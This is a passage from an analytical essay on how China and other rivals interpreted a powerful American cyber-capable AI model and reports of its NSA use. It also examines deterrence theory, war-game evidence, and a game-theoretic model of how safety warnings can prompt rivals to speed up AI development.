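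Xiao's count of publications measures attention, and a researcher may write about an American breakthrough because it helps to win funding for a Chinese laboratory. Military researchers also do not decide policy. The study makes it likely that parts of the Chinese military treat an American company's model as a sign of national strength, but it does not show whether the leadership expects an attack.

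*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, cites Xiao's finding and gives two further reasons why the line between company and state may matter little. The government can buy what the companies make, as the Pentagon showed with awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of $200 million. The government may also become more closely involved with the companies later. Even if the links stay weak, an adversary could believe they are strong.

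Some Chinese observers distinguished Anthropic from the US government when the two clashed in early 2026. The Pentagon demanded that it be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. According to ChinaTalk, some Chinese outlets sympathised with Anthropic.

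The dispute should have done little to reassure Beijing, though. Anthropic was insisting on limits to the surveillance of Americans and to weapons that operate without human control. Neither limit would stop an intelligence agency from using a model to break into a Chinese network.

### The reports about the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect American military networks. Within two weeks of the April announcement, journalists reported that the agency had Mythos Preview.

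Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing use of the model across the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, citing two sources. One source said others in the Pentagon were using it too, and one said the NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model, but most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) said Reuters could not immediately verify Axios' account.

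In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt its Mythos model and support its use, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It also reported that the agency could use the model to break into networks in China or Iran. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations.

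In August the New York Times reported that the NSA had permission to use several versions of Mythos experimentally. Antipov (2026) relayed the story on the Russian site SecurityLab in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*. The NSA was testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior American official said giving up Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament", treating a company's product as part of a national arsenal.

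All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the reports do not make clear whether the NSA has used Mythos to break into a foreign network. Looking for weak points can be preparation for an attack or ordinary intelligence work that leads to nothing further. Several headlines went beyond the evidence. The Decoder wrote in its headline that Mythos was "powering" offensive operations, but its article leaves unclear whether Anthropic's engineers took part in active ones. SecurityLab wrote in its headline that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos "on" the networks of four countries, and moved Russia to the front of the list, but Antipov's article describes a search for potential weaknesses.

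A foreign intelligence service can look beyond the headlines and may have its own sources. Its prior beliefs affect how the reports should change its estimate. Take the analyst who had raised her estimate of capability to 0.78 after a company's announcement and an outside test. Suppose she sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States, if it had such a model, would use it against her country's networks. Her estimate of the threat is then 0.78 × 0.30 = 0.23.

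The April report hardly changes her estimate of intent, because the NSA would want to try the model whether it was planning attacks or only defence. She gives that report a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1. She thinks the June report of engineers adapting the model for offensive work is four times as likely if the United States means to use the model against her country as if it does not. Together the two reports raise her odds on intent from 0.43 to 1.9, a probability of 0.66. Her estimate of the threat more than doubles, to 0.51, though she has learned nothing new about what the model can do.

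A second analyst accepts the same evidence of capability but was already 90 per cent sure of American intent. The same reports raise her confidence only to 98 per cent, and her estimate of the threat from 0.70 to 0.76. The demonstrations had a larger effect, raising her estimate from 0.18 to 0.70, because she had previously given the capability a probability of only 0.20. Chinese defence writers seem closer to the second analyst, so the news about the NSA may have mattered less in Beijing than the announcement in April. It could have mattered more to a government with no settled view of American aims.

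### What the denial of access added

The complaint about access in Bloomberg's report concerned two barriers, an American government ban and Anthropic's refusal to serve China. The government cut off foreign access to Mythos in June, and The Next Web was still citing this in August as a measure of how dangerous Washington thought the model was. The ban had ended by then. The news digest Best Practice AI listed a Reuters story of 30 June on the lifting of the restrictions. Anthropic still refused to serve China.

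For a Chinese official, the refusal has practical drawbacks, because Chinese institutes can neither test the model themselves nor use it to find flaws in Chinese software.

Withholding Mythos from China is weaker evidence that the United States intends to attack. Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state group for the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, and a company that believed this would keep its strongest cyber model out of China even if it cared only about defence. Defence is a better explanation for withholding Mythos than for withholding ordinary models used for office work, which Anthropic also does. Officials asking about "normal purposes" may have had this wider policy in mind. They had grounds to think the company hostile, since Amodei has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, as The Next Web noted. It is unknown whether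 they also concluded that Washington was using the company against them.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

It is much less clear how the other three governments read the demonstrations. RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, carried the Financial Times story in *СМИ* (2026), published before three in the morning on 5 June under a headline about Anthropic helping American intelligence services to deploy its "supermodel". Antipov's August article appeared on a site for security professionals. Both articles relayed American and British journalism to Russian readers, and neither stated a position of the Russian government. For Iran and North Korea, the main evidence is that American sources named them as places whose networks the NSA might enter, which is evidence about American plans and not about opinion in Tehran or Pyongyang.

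The Chinese record is not a reliable guide to how Iran and North Korea view the demonstrations. China's laboratories are only some months behind the American ones, so its officials can expect to have a similar model fairly soon. Iran and North Korea would depend largely on models that others release or that they steal. They might fear the American lead more for that reason, or they might see Mythos as one more tool for an opponent that could already get into their networks.

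Official silence would not show that a government was unconcerned. According to the War on the Rocks study of the Chinese army newspaper, the paper's omissions show what the institution allows itself to say rather than what it has failed to notice. A government that found Mythos operating in its networks might stay silent to keep the NSA from learning of the discovery.

### What public statements can prove

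The same caution applies to what officials did say. Chen leads a ministry whose budget and powers tend to grow with the foreign threat, and he published in the journal of a regulator that can use such warnings to justify new rules. His article appeared shortly before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump in the United States on 24 September, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg did so in the run-up to the same meeting. A negotiator who wants access to American models, or fewer export controls, has reason to let the other side know that lacking those models is causing alarm.

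Officials gave much the same account to Bloomberg and to Chen's readers. The two accounts would confirm each other if they were independent, but the second adds little to the first if both were part of one effort to prepare for the summit.

Chen did not accuse the United States of attacking China with Mythos, and this counts against the idea that he was simply exaggerating. The accusation would have strengthened every part of his case, and outsiders could not easily have disproved it. His ministry may have found no such attack, or found one and kept it secret. Either way, his published warning claimed no more than the demonstrations had shown, which suggests that he or his staff had read them with some care.

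The officials' complaint about access also suggests that they did not see Mythos as mere marketing, since a government gains little by asking for a model that does not work. But asking is easy, and a government might do it only to embarrass the side that refuses. As with the NCSC's advice to British organisations, an expensive programme of repairs would be better evidence of what officials believe.

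## Whether showing a capability deters attack

A government may believe everything a demonstration shows and still carry out a planned attack. For deterrence by punishment to work, the government must also know who is threatening retaliation and which acts would bring it, and must expect the threat to be carried out. Erica Borghard (who now publishes as Erica Lonergan) and Jacquelyn Schneider described similar requirements in the political science outlet Good Authority. They added that rivals do not believe a signal sent too early in a crisis, and that one sent too late has no effect.

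### What a laboratory's announcement supplies

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the outside tests that followed gave rivals reason to believe that American models could do a great deal of harm. Anthropic published the announcement under its own name, so the source was clear. But a company has no authority to retaliate for an attack on the United States, and Anthropic did not say which acts would bring a response, so a foreign official who read the announcement would not have learned what to refrain from.

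The announcement also did not show that Washington would act. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson describe war games in which American policymakers faced crises over destructive cyberattacks and had no coherent framework for thinking about such a conflict. A rival that had noticed this would discount an American threat however good the AI models were. The later reports suggested that the NSA was willing to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, but not that the United States was committed to retaliating for a particular attack.

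Governments can send stronger signals. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* describes how Donald Trump's first administration publicised American cyber operations against Iran and Russia, mostly through unnamed officials. These were costly signals, because publicity makes the tools harder to use again. Before the 2020 election, officials went further and told newspapers they were developing information warfare tactics against Russia's leaders to deter Moscow from meddling. Such a public threat ties a government's hands, because voters will expect it to follow through and backing down would damage its credibility, so it can also lead to escalation. By comparison, Anthropic gave up little by making its announcement and did not commit anyone to act.

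### Whether publicised repairs deter

Deterrence by denial avoids most of these difficulties because the defender only has to convince attackers that they will probably fail. It does not have to make a threat, specify which attacks it would punish or know who the attacker is. The repairs that followed the Mythos announcement might help. A state that holds a zero-day in Linux has to check whether the latest patches have removed the flaw, and it cannot know whether the flaw will still be there in a month.

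Suppose a state has an exploit, and each month there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody patches the flaw it relies on. The chance that the exploit still works after a year is 0.9^12, or about 28 per cent. If defenders with AI models raise the monthly risk to 25 per cent, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. A government saving the exploit for a future crisis could no longer rely on it and would have a reason to use it soon. Faster patching might therefore bring some attacks forward.

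Denial works only where owners install the patches, and attackers can look for owners who have not. An attacker usually loses little when an intrusion fails, so it can try another target. News that a well-run bank has repaired its systems may therefore protect the bank but lead the attacker to target a local council instead.

### A game about claims that nobody can check

Most states that threaten retaliation in cyberspace cannot prove they can carry it out. RAND researchers Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) used game theory in their working paper *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* to study whether such threats can deter anyone.

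The game has an attacker and a defender, who is randomly assigned to be strong or weak at retaliation. The defender knows its own strength, but the attacker knows only the odds. The defender first claims to be strong or weak, and making the claim does not itself reduce the defender's payoff. The attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender's alarm is more likely to sound after an attack, but it can miss one or sound when this attacker has done nothing. The defender then decides whether to retaliate.

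The attacker gains 1 from an attack but suffers if the defender retaliates, and suffers more if the defender is strong. It also suffers if the defender retaliates against it by mistake. The defender loses 1 from an attack, recovers part of that by retaliating against the right party, and loses if it retaliates against an innocent one.

Welburn and colleagues first solved a simpler version, in which both sides know how strong the defender is. If retaliation hurts enough and the alarm is fairly reliable, the solution is

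probability of attack = (f × w) ÷ (d × r + f × w),

where d is the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, f the chance of a false alarm, r the amount the defender recovers by retaliating correctly, and w the cost of retaliating by mistake. The attacker strikes just often enough to leave the defender unsure whether an alarm is worth acting on. With d = 0.8, f = 0.45, r = 0.9 and w = 0.8, it attacks 33 per cent of the time. If better detection cuts false alarms to 0.10, it attacks 10 per cent of the time.

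The formula does not include how much retaliation hurts the attacker, so once retaliation hurts enough for the formula to apply, making it more painful does not reduce attacks. Better attribution does reduce them. A state that rivals already consider capable may therefore gain more from improving its ability to identify attackers than from another demonstration of its capability. Attacks never stop completely in the model because attribution is never perfect.

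In the full game, the attacker does not know how strong the defender is. The defender cannot always be honest, because if attackers believed every claim, some defenders would do better by lying, usually weak ones claiming to be strong. Attackers may then ignore claims entirely. Claims can still carry some information when a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one sometimes bluffs and sometimes admits it is weak. For this to happen, the defender must be good at attribution and must not be too likely to be strong. A weak defender's retaliation must also be mild enough that an attacker certain to suffer it either way would rather attack.

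In the paper's main example, the defender is strong 40 per cent of the time. The attacker strikes with probability 0.772 if it ignores the defender's claims of strength, and 0.715 if those claims are partly informative. The paper's main result is that cheap talk can reduce attacks somewhat but cannot end them.

The average combines two very different attack probabilities. The paper's formulas give about 0.87 after a claim of strength and 0.41 after an admission of weakness, so all of the reduction comes from defenders that admit weakness. In this example, a defender that claims strength always retaliates, whether or not its alarm has sounded, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. A defender that admits weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and not always then, so an attacker that holds back often avoids retaliation.

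Punishment deters only if the rival can avoid it by showing restraint. Many Chinese defence writers already assumed that the United States would use its technology against China. If officials in Beijing believe that the NSA will use Mythos against Chinese networks whatever China does, a demonstration of a more impressive model gives them no additional reason for restraint.

Whether informative claims help, and by how much, depends on the outcome they are compared with. With the same figures, the paper's formulas allow other outcomes in which the attacker ignores the claims. In one, it attacks about 41 per cent of the time, which makes informative claims look harmful by comparison. In another, it always attacks, which makes them look very useful. Welburn and colleagues left open how real opponents would settle on one outcome or another.

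They also found cases of "anti-deterrence", in which a defender benefits from signals that bring more attacks. In one example, the probability of attack rises from 0.260 to 0.729, but the defender's average loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249, because the defender retaliates by mistake less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong. The example assumes that a strong defender recovers 90 per cent of its loss by retaliating. Such a recovery is hard to imagine after an attack on a hospital or a power station.

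### What players do in war games

Unlike players in a mathematical game, officials in a crisis do not understand each other's options perfectly. Borghard and Schneider reported early evidence from war games that players often try to send signals through cyber operations, but that the intended targets either miss the signals or dismiss them as incidental. The published games better support the claim that targets dismiss such signals than the claim that they miss them.

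Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examines six games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. The adversary launched large cyberattacks in all six, some of them with nuclear effects in allied countries. Although the organisers told the players who was responsible, none of the teams playing the American side chose to respond to the cyberattacks. One player explained that cyber is "different psychologically".

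Schneider could not establish why the players did not respond. They may have relied on American conventional superiority, or a virtual attack may not provoke the instinctive reaction that a physical one does. Either way, if experienced officials did not respond to a damaging attack from a known attacker, a foreign government might easily ignore a press release about a model's test scores.

A later series, the International Crisis Wargame, provides more evidence about senders. *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) analysed two years of play with more than 500 people. Teams used cyber operations mostly to shape public narratives before a war and to support military operations after escalation. The cyber operations had little influence on how violent the crises became.

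*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the design more fully. There were 580 players in 115 teams, about 71 per cent of them American and most of them senior professionals. Each team of four to six people acted as a cabinet and planned a response to a neighbour that had seized disputed territory. The researchers varied whether the team had a cyber weapon against the neighbour's nuclear command, and whether the neighbour had one against the team's. In the milder of two crises, 40 per cent of teams launched cyber attacks on military targets and 30 per cent on civilian ones, though teams relied mainly on diplomacy and sanctions.

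No opposing team read or reacted to these plans. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series* describes the game as "one-sided". This design made it easier to compare teams, but the series cannot show whether a real opponent would have noticed or understood a signal.

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) directly tested how people respond to threats they receive. In its game, Tantalus, a player chooses an action and then sees any threats that other players have made. If a threat is relevant to the planned action, the player can change the plan before carrying it out. This lets the researchers observe planned attacks that a threat prevented, which is almost impossible in real life. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

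When threatened, players who were preparing a cyberattack were as likely to back down as those preparing a conventional one. Threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. Players also made far fewer threats when they faced possible cyberattacks than when they faced physical ones, apparently because they thought intrusions were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

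Booth and Reddie's result is the best experimental support for the idea that cyberattacks can be deterred, but it concerns explicit threats. Every player in the game, Tantalus, who received a threat knew who had sent it and what it was about. A laboratory that announces a powerful model sends no such message, so the game provides little evidence about whether the announcement alone would make anyone back down. Booth and Reddie also acknowledge the usual concern that players may not behave as real policymakers would.

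### Attaching a message

A cyber operation is a poor signal by itself. It depends on stealth, the victim may take it for an ordinary fault, and the sender cannot control when the victim discovers it. Borghard and Schneider give the example of intrusions into India's power grid, reportedly Chinese, during a border confrontation between the two countries. Some analysts thought China meant to warn India against escalation, but if so, the warning seems to have arrived too late to matter.

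Borghard and Schneider allow that such operations can serve as signals if a private message, an official statement or even a leak to a newspaper tells the target who acted and why. They cite work by Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski that applies this reasoning to cyberspace. They also cite the American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election, in which Barack Obama used the nuclear hotline to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering directly with the results.

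The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) argued that cyber operations had tended to calm disputes between great powers by giving them a way to influence each other without military force. The Council's later paper, *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warned that an operation meant to calm a crisis could make it worse. Policymakers have no direct experience of using cyber operations to calm a crisis.

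An AI demonstration could also support a specific threat. The US government might tell Beijing privately that a destructive attack on American hospitals would bring a specified response, and point to the published tests as proof that it had the means. Beijing would know from the message which act would bring a response and who would respond, and the tests would make the capability easier to believe. If Washington sent such a message alongside the April announcement, it has not become public.

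### Deterrence in Chinese military writing

The American and Chinese governments may not mean the same thing by deterrence. American strategists normally use the word for persuading an opponent not to do something. The Chinese term *weishe* also covers compellence, which means using threats or displays of force to make an opponent act or submit. Segal, in *An Expansive, and Dangerous, Chinese View on Cyber Deterrence*, explains the difference using an article by Yuan Yi, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences.

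Yuan described four forms of cyber deterrence. A state can publicise the results of technical tests, display its equipment, or hold exercises. Displays might include white papers, newspaper articles, and social media misinformation to frighten the enemy. The fourth form is actual combat. A state that believes its opponent is about to start a war may attack critical defensive networks. Yuan called this "preventive, restraining deterrence", though in American terms it would be a pre-emptive attack. Yuan also wanted cyber forces to map foreign networks in peacetime and leave hidden access and destructive code for later use.

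On this view, a widely reported test of an American model closely resembles deterrence, even if the evaluator only wanted to inform the public. A Chinese officer who shared Yuan's ideas might take the announcements about Mythos as an attempt to frighten China, and the reported NSA search for weak points in Chinese infrastructure as the preparation that goes with it. Americans could make the opposite mistake. An engineer who finds Chinese code hidden in an American power company will probably think China is preparing an attack, although whoever put it there may have meant to deter one.

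Yuan recognised that cyber deterrence has problems, including the risk that defenders will patch the flaw a weapon depends on. Most Chinese analysts whose work is public doubt that deterrence works in cyberspace at all. Segal thought Yuan's article was unlikely to be an authoritative statement of military thinking, but just as unlikely to be far outside the mainstream. It dates from the Obama years, so it may not reflect how Chinese officers think in 2026.

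### Chinese-linked hacking after April

The demonstrations do not seem to have frightened China into stopping its cyber operations. In a joint warning on 26 August 2026, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force described a China-linked hacking group called QTFY. The group had broken into networks in the United States and abroad, and its targets included defence suppliers, telecommunications companies, local governments and universities. It used both zero-days and flaws that already had patches, traded malware and exploits with freelance hackers, and hid its traffic behind compromised household and office devices.

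Another case involved AI directly. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discussed the security company Bitdefender's report on a group it calls SilkParasite. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled intruder who stays in a network for a long time.) SilkParasite spied on governments in Central Asia with seven families of remote-control software, five of them previously unknown.

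Bitdefender found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which suggest that an AI model helped write the code. Two of the programs shared a design but used different programming languages, as if a model had built both from one specification. Bitdefender conceded that the evidence was not conclusive, and it had only medium confidence in the link to China.

These cases show that the demonstrations did not stop Chinese-linked hacking, but they are much weaker evidence against a modest effect. QTFY dates from 2018, and the NSA did not compare the group's activity before and after April. SilkParasite's known targets were in Central Asia, and the United States had not promised to retaliate for attacks there. Both groups' reported work looks mainly like espionage, which the United States also carries out and has never credibly threatened to punish with force. The August reports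 would look the same if China kept spying but held back from attacking the American power grid.

To measure deterrence, a researcher would need to know how many attacks China would have made without the demonstrations. Booth and Reddie illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary country that receives a nuclear threat and then does nothing. The threat may have worked, or the country may never have planned an attack. Continued cyber activity is just as ambiguous, because the demonstrations may have reduced it, or increased it by prompting Chinese agencies to spy harder on American AI companies and their suppliers.

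The August evidence suggests that exposing a group's tools, a common punishment, is becoming less effective. After exposure, other defenders learn to recognise the tools and the group has to build new ones. Uren expects SilkParasite to recover fairly quickly, because AI has made it faster to write replacements. Using more families of malware also makes it harder to connect separate intrusions to one group, and in Welburn's model, worse attribution leads to more attacks.

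Sanctions have a similar weakness. In August the United States sanctioned six hackers working for Iran's intelligence ministry. Hamid Kashfi, a researcher who studies Iranian hacking, told Uren that people in Iran had treated earlier sanctions as a "stamp of approval" and that some of those named had received rewards. This time the US Treasury added that two of the hackers had also stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company, a disclosure that might embarrass them with their employer.

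### Proposals for a declared American policy

No laboratory can draw the missing line or make the missing commitment, so some researchers want the US government to do it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first in importance, but it was not among the ten most cost-effective measures, a ranking that also accounted for how difficult each would be.

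Such a strategy would protect the models themselves. Private companies own the most advanced American models, and the government has not clearly said what it would do if a foreign state stole or sabotaged one. A rival might reasonably judge the risk of trying acceptable.

Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely secret internal policy and a shorter public declaration. The internal policy would match hostile acts, such as stealing a model, damaging a data centre or coercing an employee, with proportionate responses that might include sanctions and diplomatic measures. In the declaration, the government would tell rivals that such acts have consequences but leave the exact response vague, so that it would not be bound to escalate. No office is currently responsible for writing either document.

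Attribution would remain a problem. Gekker and colleagues think that the US government can usually identify the source of a major operation but finds it harder to prove its case in public. As part of the strategy, the government would therefore have to decide in advance how to act when the accused state denied responsibility.

Some evidence supports declaring a few firm lines instead of many vague ones. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2017), in *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017*, ran a two-day game in which about 125 people from industry and government faced 66 cyberattacks across 14 sectors. Attacks on the nuclear sector, and on sectors that much of the economy depends on, were the most likely to become national security crises. The researchers recommended that the government focus its declared deterrence on perhaps five sectors: energy, transport, communications,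 water and nuclear power. AI was not among the 14 sectors, so adding it would require a new judgment about what the country cannot do without.

Gekker and colleagues warn that declaring AI systems strategic assets could also show rivals how valuable and exposed those systems are, and so encourage the attacks that the policy aims to prevent. A threat made to protect the power grid would not carry this risk, because every government already knows how valuable a power grid is.

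## How a demonstration leads rivals to speed up

A government that has seen what an American model can do may decide to build a similar one sooner than planned. Its leaders may fear falling behind, and its researchers may have learned that a difficult task is possible. Anyone there who wants more money for AI also gains an argument for it.

### Fear, proof and budgets

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game to look for the fear of falling behind. Players, 338 of whom appear in the main analysis, raced in pairs over at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied the race would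 suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. They then found that players responded to each other. If a player was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just played Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These findings need a new test, because the researchers looked for them only after their main predictions had failed. The players could also see every move their opponent made, whereas a government has to rely on spies, published research and demonstrations.

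An example of the second motive, proof that a thing can be done, comes from mathematics. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours that somebody outside the company had made a breakthrough. A demonstration backed by outside tests gives rivals much better evidence than a rumour does that a thing can be done.

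A successful demonstration helps officials and companies that already wanted to spend more, as happens with ordinary weapons. A rise in spending afterwards may therefore owe as much to their lobbying as to any new fear among leaders. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judged it likely that smaller wars speed up military competition over AI, because they show what the technology can do on a battlefield. Their ratings express confidence about the direction of an effect, not its size.

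### A warning with two audiences

Defenders learned from the April announcement of Mythos Preview that they had to repair their software, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model that could find the flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding, who works at the School of Finance of Renmin University of China, wrote a paper with this announcement in mind, asking when such a warning makes a competitor speed up and whether the warning still makes everyone safer.

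The model has two laboratories, a sender and a rival. The sender tests its AI system and may find a hazard, meaning verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a technical milestone the rival could still reach. If the sender finds a hazard, it can publish a warning or stay silent. Publishing has a reporting cost, which covers outside checks and the removal of details that would help attackers.

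A warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly reveal the sender's progress. The rival can still draw a conclusion, because advanced laboratories find hazards more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, compared with 10 per cent of those that do not. The example uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
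| vH | Rival's gain from speeding up if the sender is advanced | 10 |
| vL | Rival's gain from speeding up if the sender is not advanced | 0 |
| c | Rival's cost of speeding up | 3 |
| h | Extra risk cost to the rival of rushing when the hazard is real | 3 |
| KH | Loss to an advanced sender if the rival speeds up | 3 |
| KL | Loss to any other sender if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| k | Sender's reporting cost | Anywhere from 0 to 12, all equally likely |
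| b | Sender's benefit from warning | 4 or 7 |

Suppose the rival sees a warning and believes with probability m that the sender is advanced. Its expected gain from speeding up is

m × vH + (1 − m) × vL − c − h.

The gain is zero when m equals the pursuit threshold

u = (c + h − vL) ÷ (vH − vL).

Here u = (3 + 3 − 0) ÷ (10 − 0) = 0.6, so the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Without any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by speeding up, so it keeps to its planned pace.

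A laboratory deciding whether to warn expects that its rival may speed up in response. If the rival never sped up, any laboratory would warn when its reporting cost was below b. If the rival speeds up after a fraction x of warnings, that threshold falls to b − 3x for an advanced laboratory and b − x for any other. Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have a more valuable lead to lose.

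The silence of advanced laboratories limits how often the rival can profitably speed up. When b = 4, if the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones, and the rival would do better to speed up. If it always sped up, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that they would send only 44 per cent of warnings, and the rival would be wasting its money. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.61 per cent of warnings, and 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. An advanced laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 then withholds evidence that it would publish if it were not advanced.

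### When pursuit outweighs the repairs

In the example, each warning lets defenders reduce the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that speeds up in response adds 4. At b = 4, the rival speeds up after about 61 per cent of warnings, so the average warning changes the probability by 0.6061 × 4 − 3, or about −0.6 points, and makes both laboratories safer. At b = 7, the rival always speeds up and each warning adds 1 point of risk, but the benefit of warning is large enough to keep many advanced laboratories publishing. The two effects cancel out at b = 4.95, where the rival reacts to 75 per cent of warnings. Risk is lowest at about b = 2.5.

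Part of the benefit b is the sender's own protection from the accident, worth 0.75 in both cases. The rest is any outside reward for warning, such as a subsidy or publicity, which accounts for the difference between 4 and 7. Ding proves that when a laboratory gets no outside reward, its voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. This is because such a laboratory would publish, and accept the competitive loss, only if the repairs were worth more to it than the added danger from the rival.

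That guarantee can fail when a warning also brings in customers or investors. Altman's remark and the Chinese complaints about a sales pitch therefore raise a safety question, even if everything Anthropic published was accurate. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its benefit from the April announcement was commercial.

As the reward rises towards the point where pursuit becomes certain, laboratories publish more warnings and the rival reacts to a larger share of them, but the share that comes from advanced laboratories stays at 60 per cent. An outsider who checked only whether the warnings were true, or whether their senders had become more advanced, would notice no change and could miss the danger.

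Ding then gives the sender another choice, a confidential report to defenders that the rival never sees. It reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the sender instead of 4. When this option is available and b = 4, the rival speeds up after only 8.33 per cent of public warnings.

The reason is that an advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but escapes an expected loss of 3x. If x were above 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.33 per cent, every advanced laboratory would choose confidentiality. The rival would then know that public warnings came only from the others and would stop reacting to them. The results compare as follows:

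| | b = 4 | b = 7 | b = 4 with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard they have found | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60.00% | 60.87% | 60.00% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
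| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

The changes in the last row are small because most laboratories in the example find no hazard to report. The confidential channel still makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large, since more laboratories report and the rival seldom reacts. This advantage depends on the rival not learning of the reports, because advanced laboratories would otherwise lose their reason to use the channel.

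### How far the model applies to governments

Ding's laboratories are firms competing for markets, and the hazard is an accident that would hurt both of them. Confirming the hazard gives the rival a reason to be careful, so h is positive. A Chinese official reading about Mythos may worry less about a shared accident than about an American agency using the model on Chinese networks. For that official, proof of the danger is a reason to speed up. If confirming the hazard made speeding up worth 2 more to the rival, instead of 3 less, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.1. At b = 4, the rival would then speed up after every warning, no matter how many advanced laboratories stayed silent.

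The model also leaves out direct reports of capability. As Ding acknowledges, Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors did not have to guess its progress from the warning alone. In the model, rivals discount a warning because the most advanced laboratories tend to keep quiet. That discount hardly applies to a company that has published its success rate at attacking Firefox, so the model probably understates how strongly the April announcement would push a competitor to react.

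The prediction reverses if the rival cannot catch up. Learning that a laboratory is advanced then makes further investment look wasteful to the rival, so an advanced laboratory has reason to advertise its lead. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so a Chinese reader of the April announcement would have been in the situation Ding analyses. Iran and North Korea may be closer to the reverse case, at least if they would have to train their own models.

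Secrecy can also encourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that try to keep to a slower pace but see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rivals respond, and the more tempting it is to speed up. In an invented example, a firm gains 10 units a month from a secret lead and loses 40 when its rival finds out and retaliates, so speeding up is worthwhile if the secret lasts more than four months. Ding's rival always keeps to its planned pace when it hears nothing, but a government that expects its opponent to hide progress might not.

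### The Cyber Grand Challenge and China's Robot Hacking Games

The best-documented case of a country copying another's cyber demonstration began in August 2016, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Las Vegas final of a contest for computers that find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help. Over 100 teams had entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Seven reached the final and competed for nearly $4 million in front of 5,000 people, as DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reported. The machines scored points by patching their own software, keeping it running well and attacking the other teams' machines.

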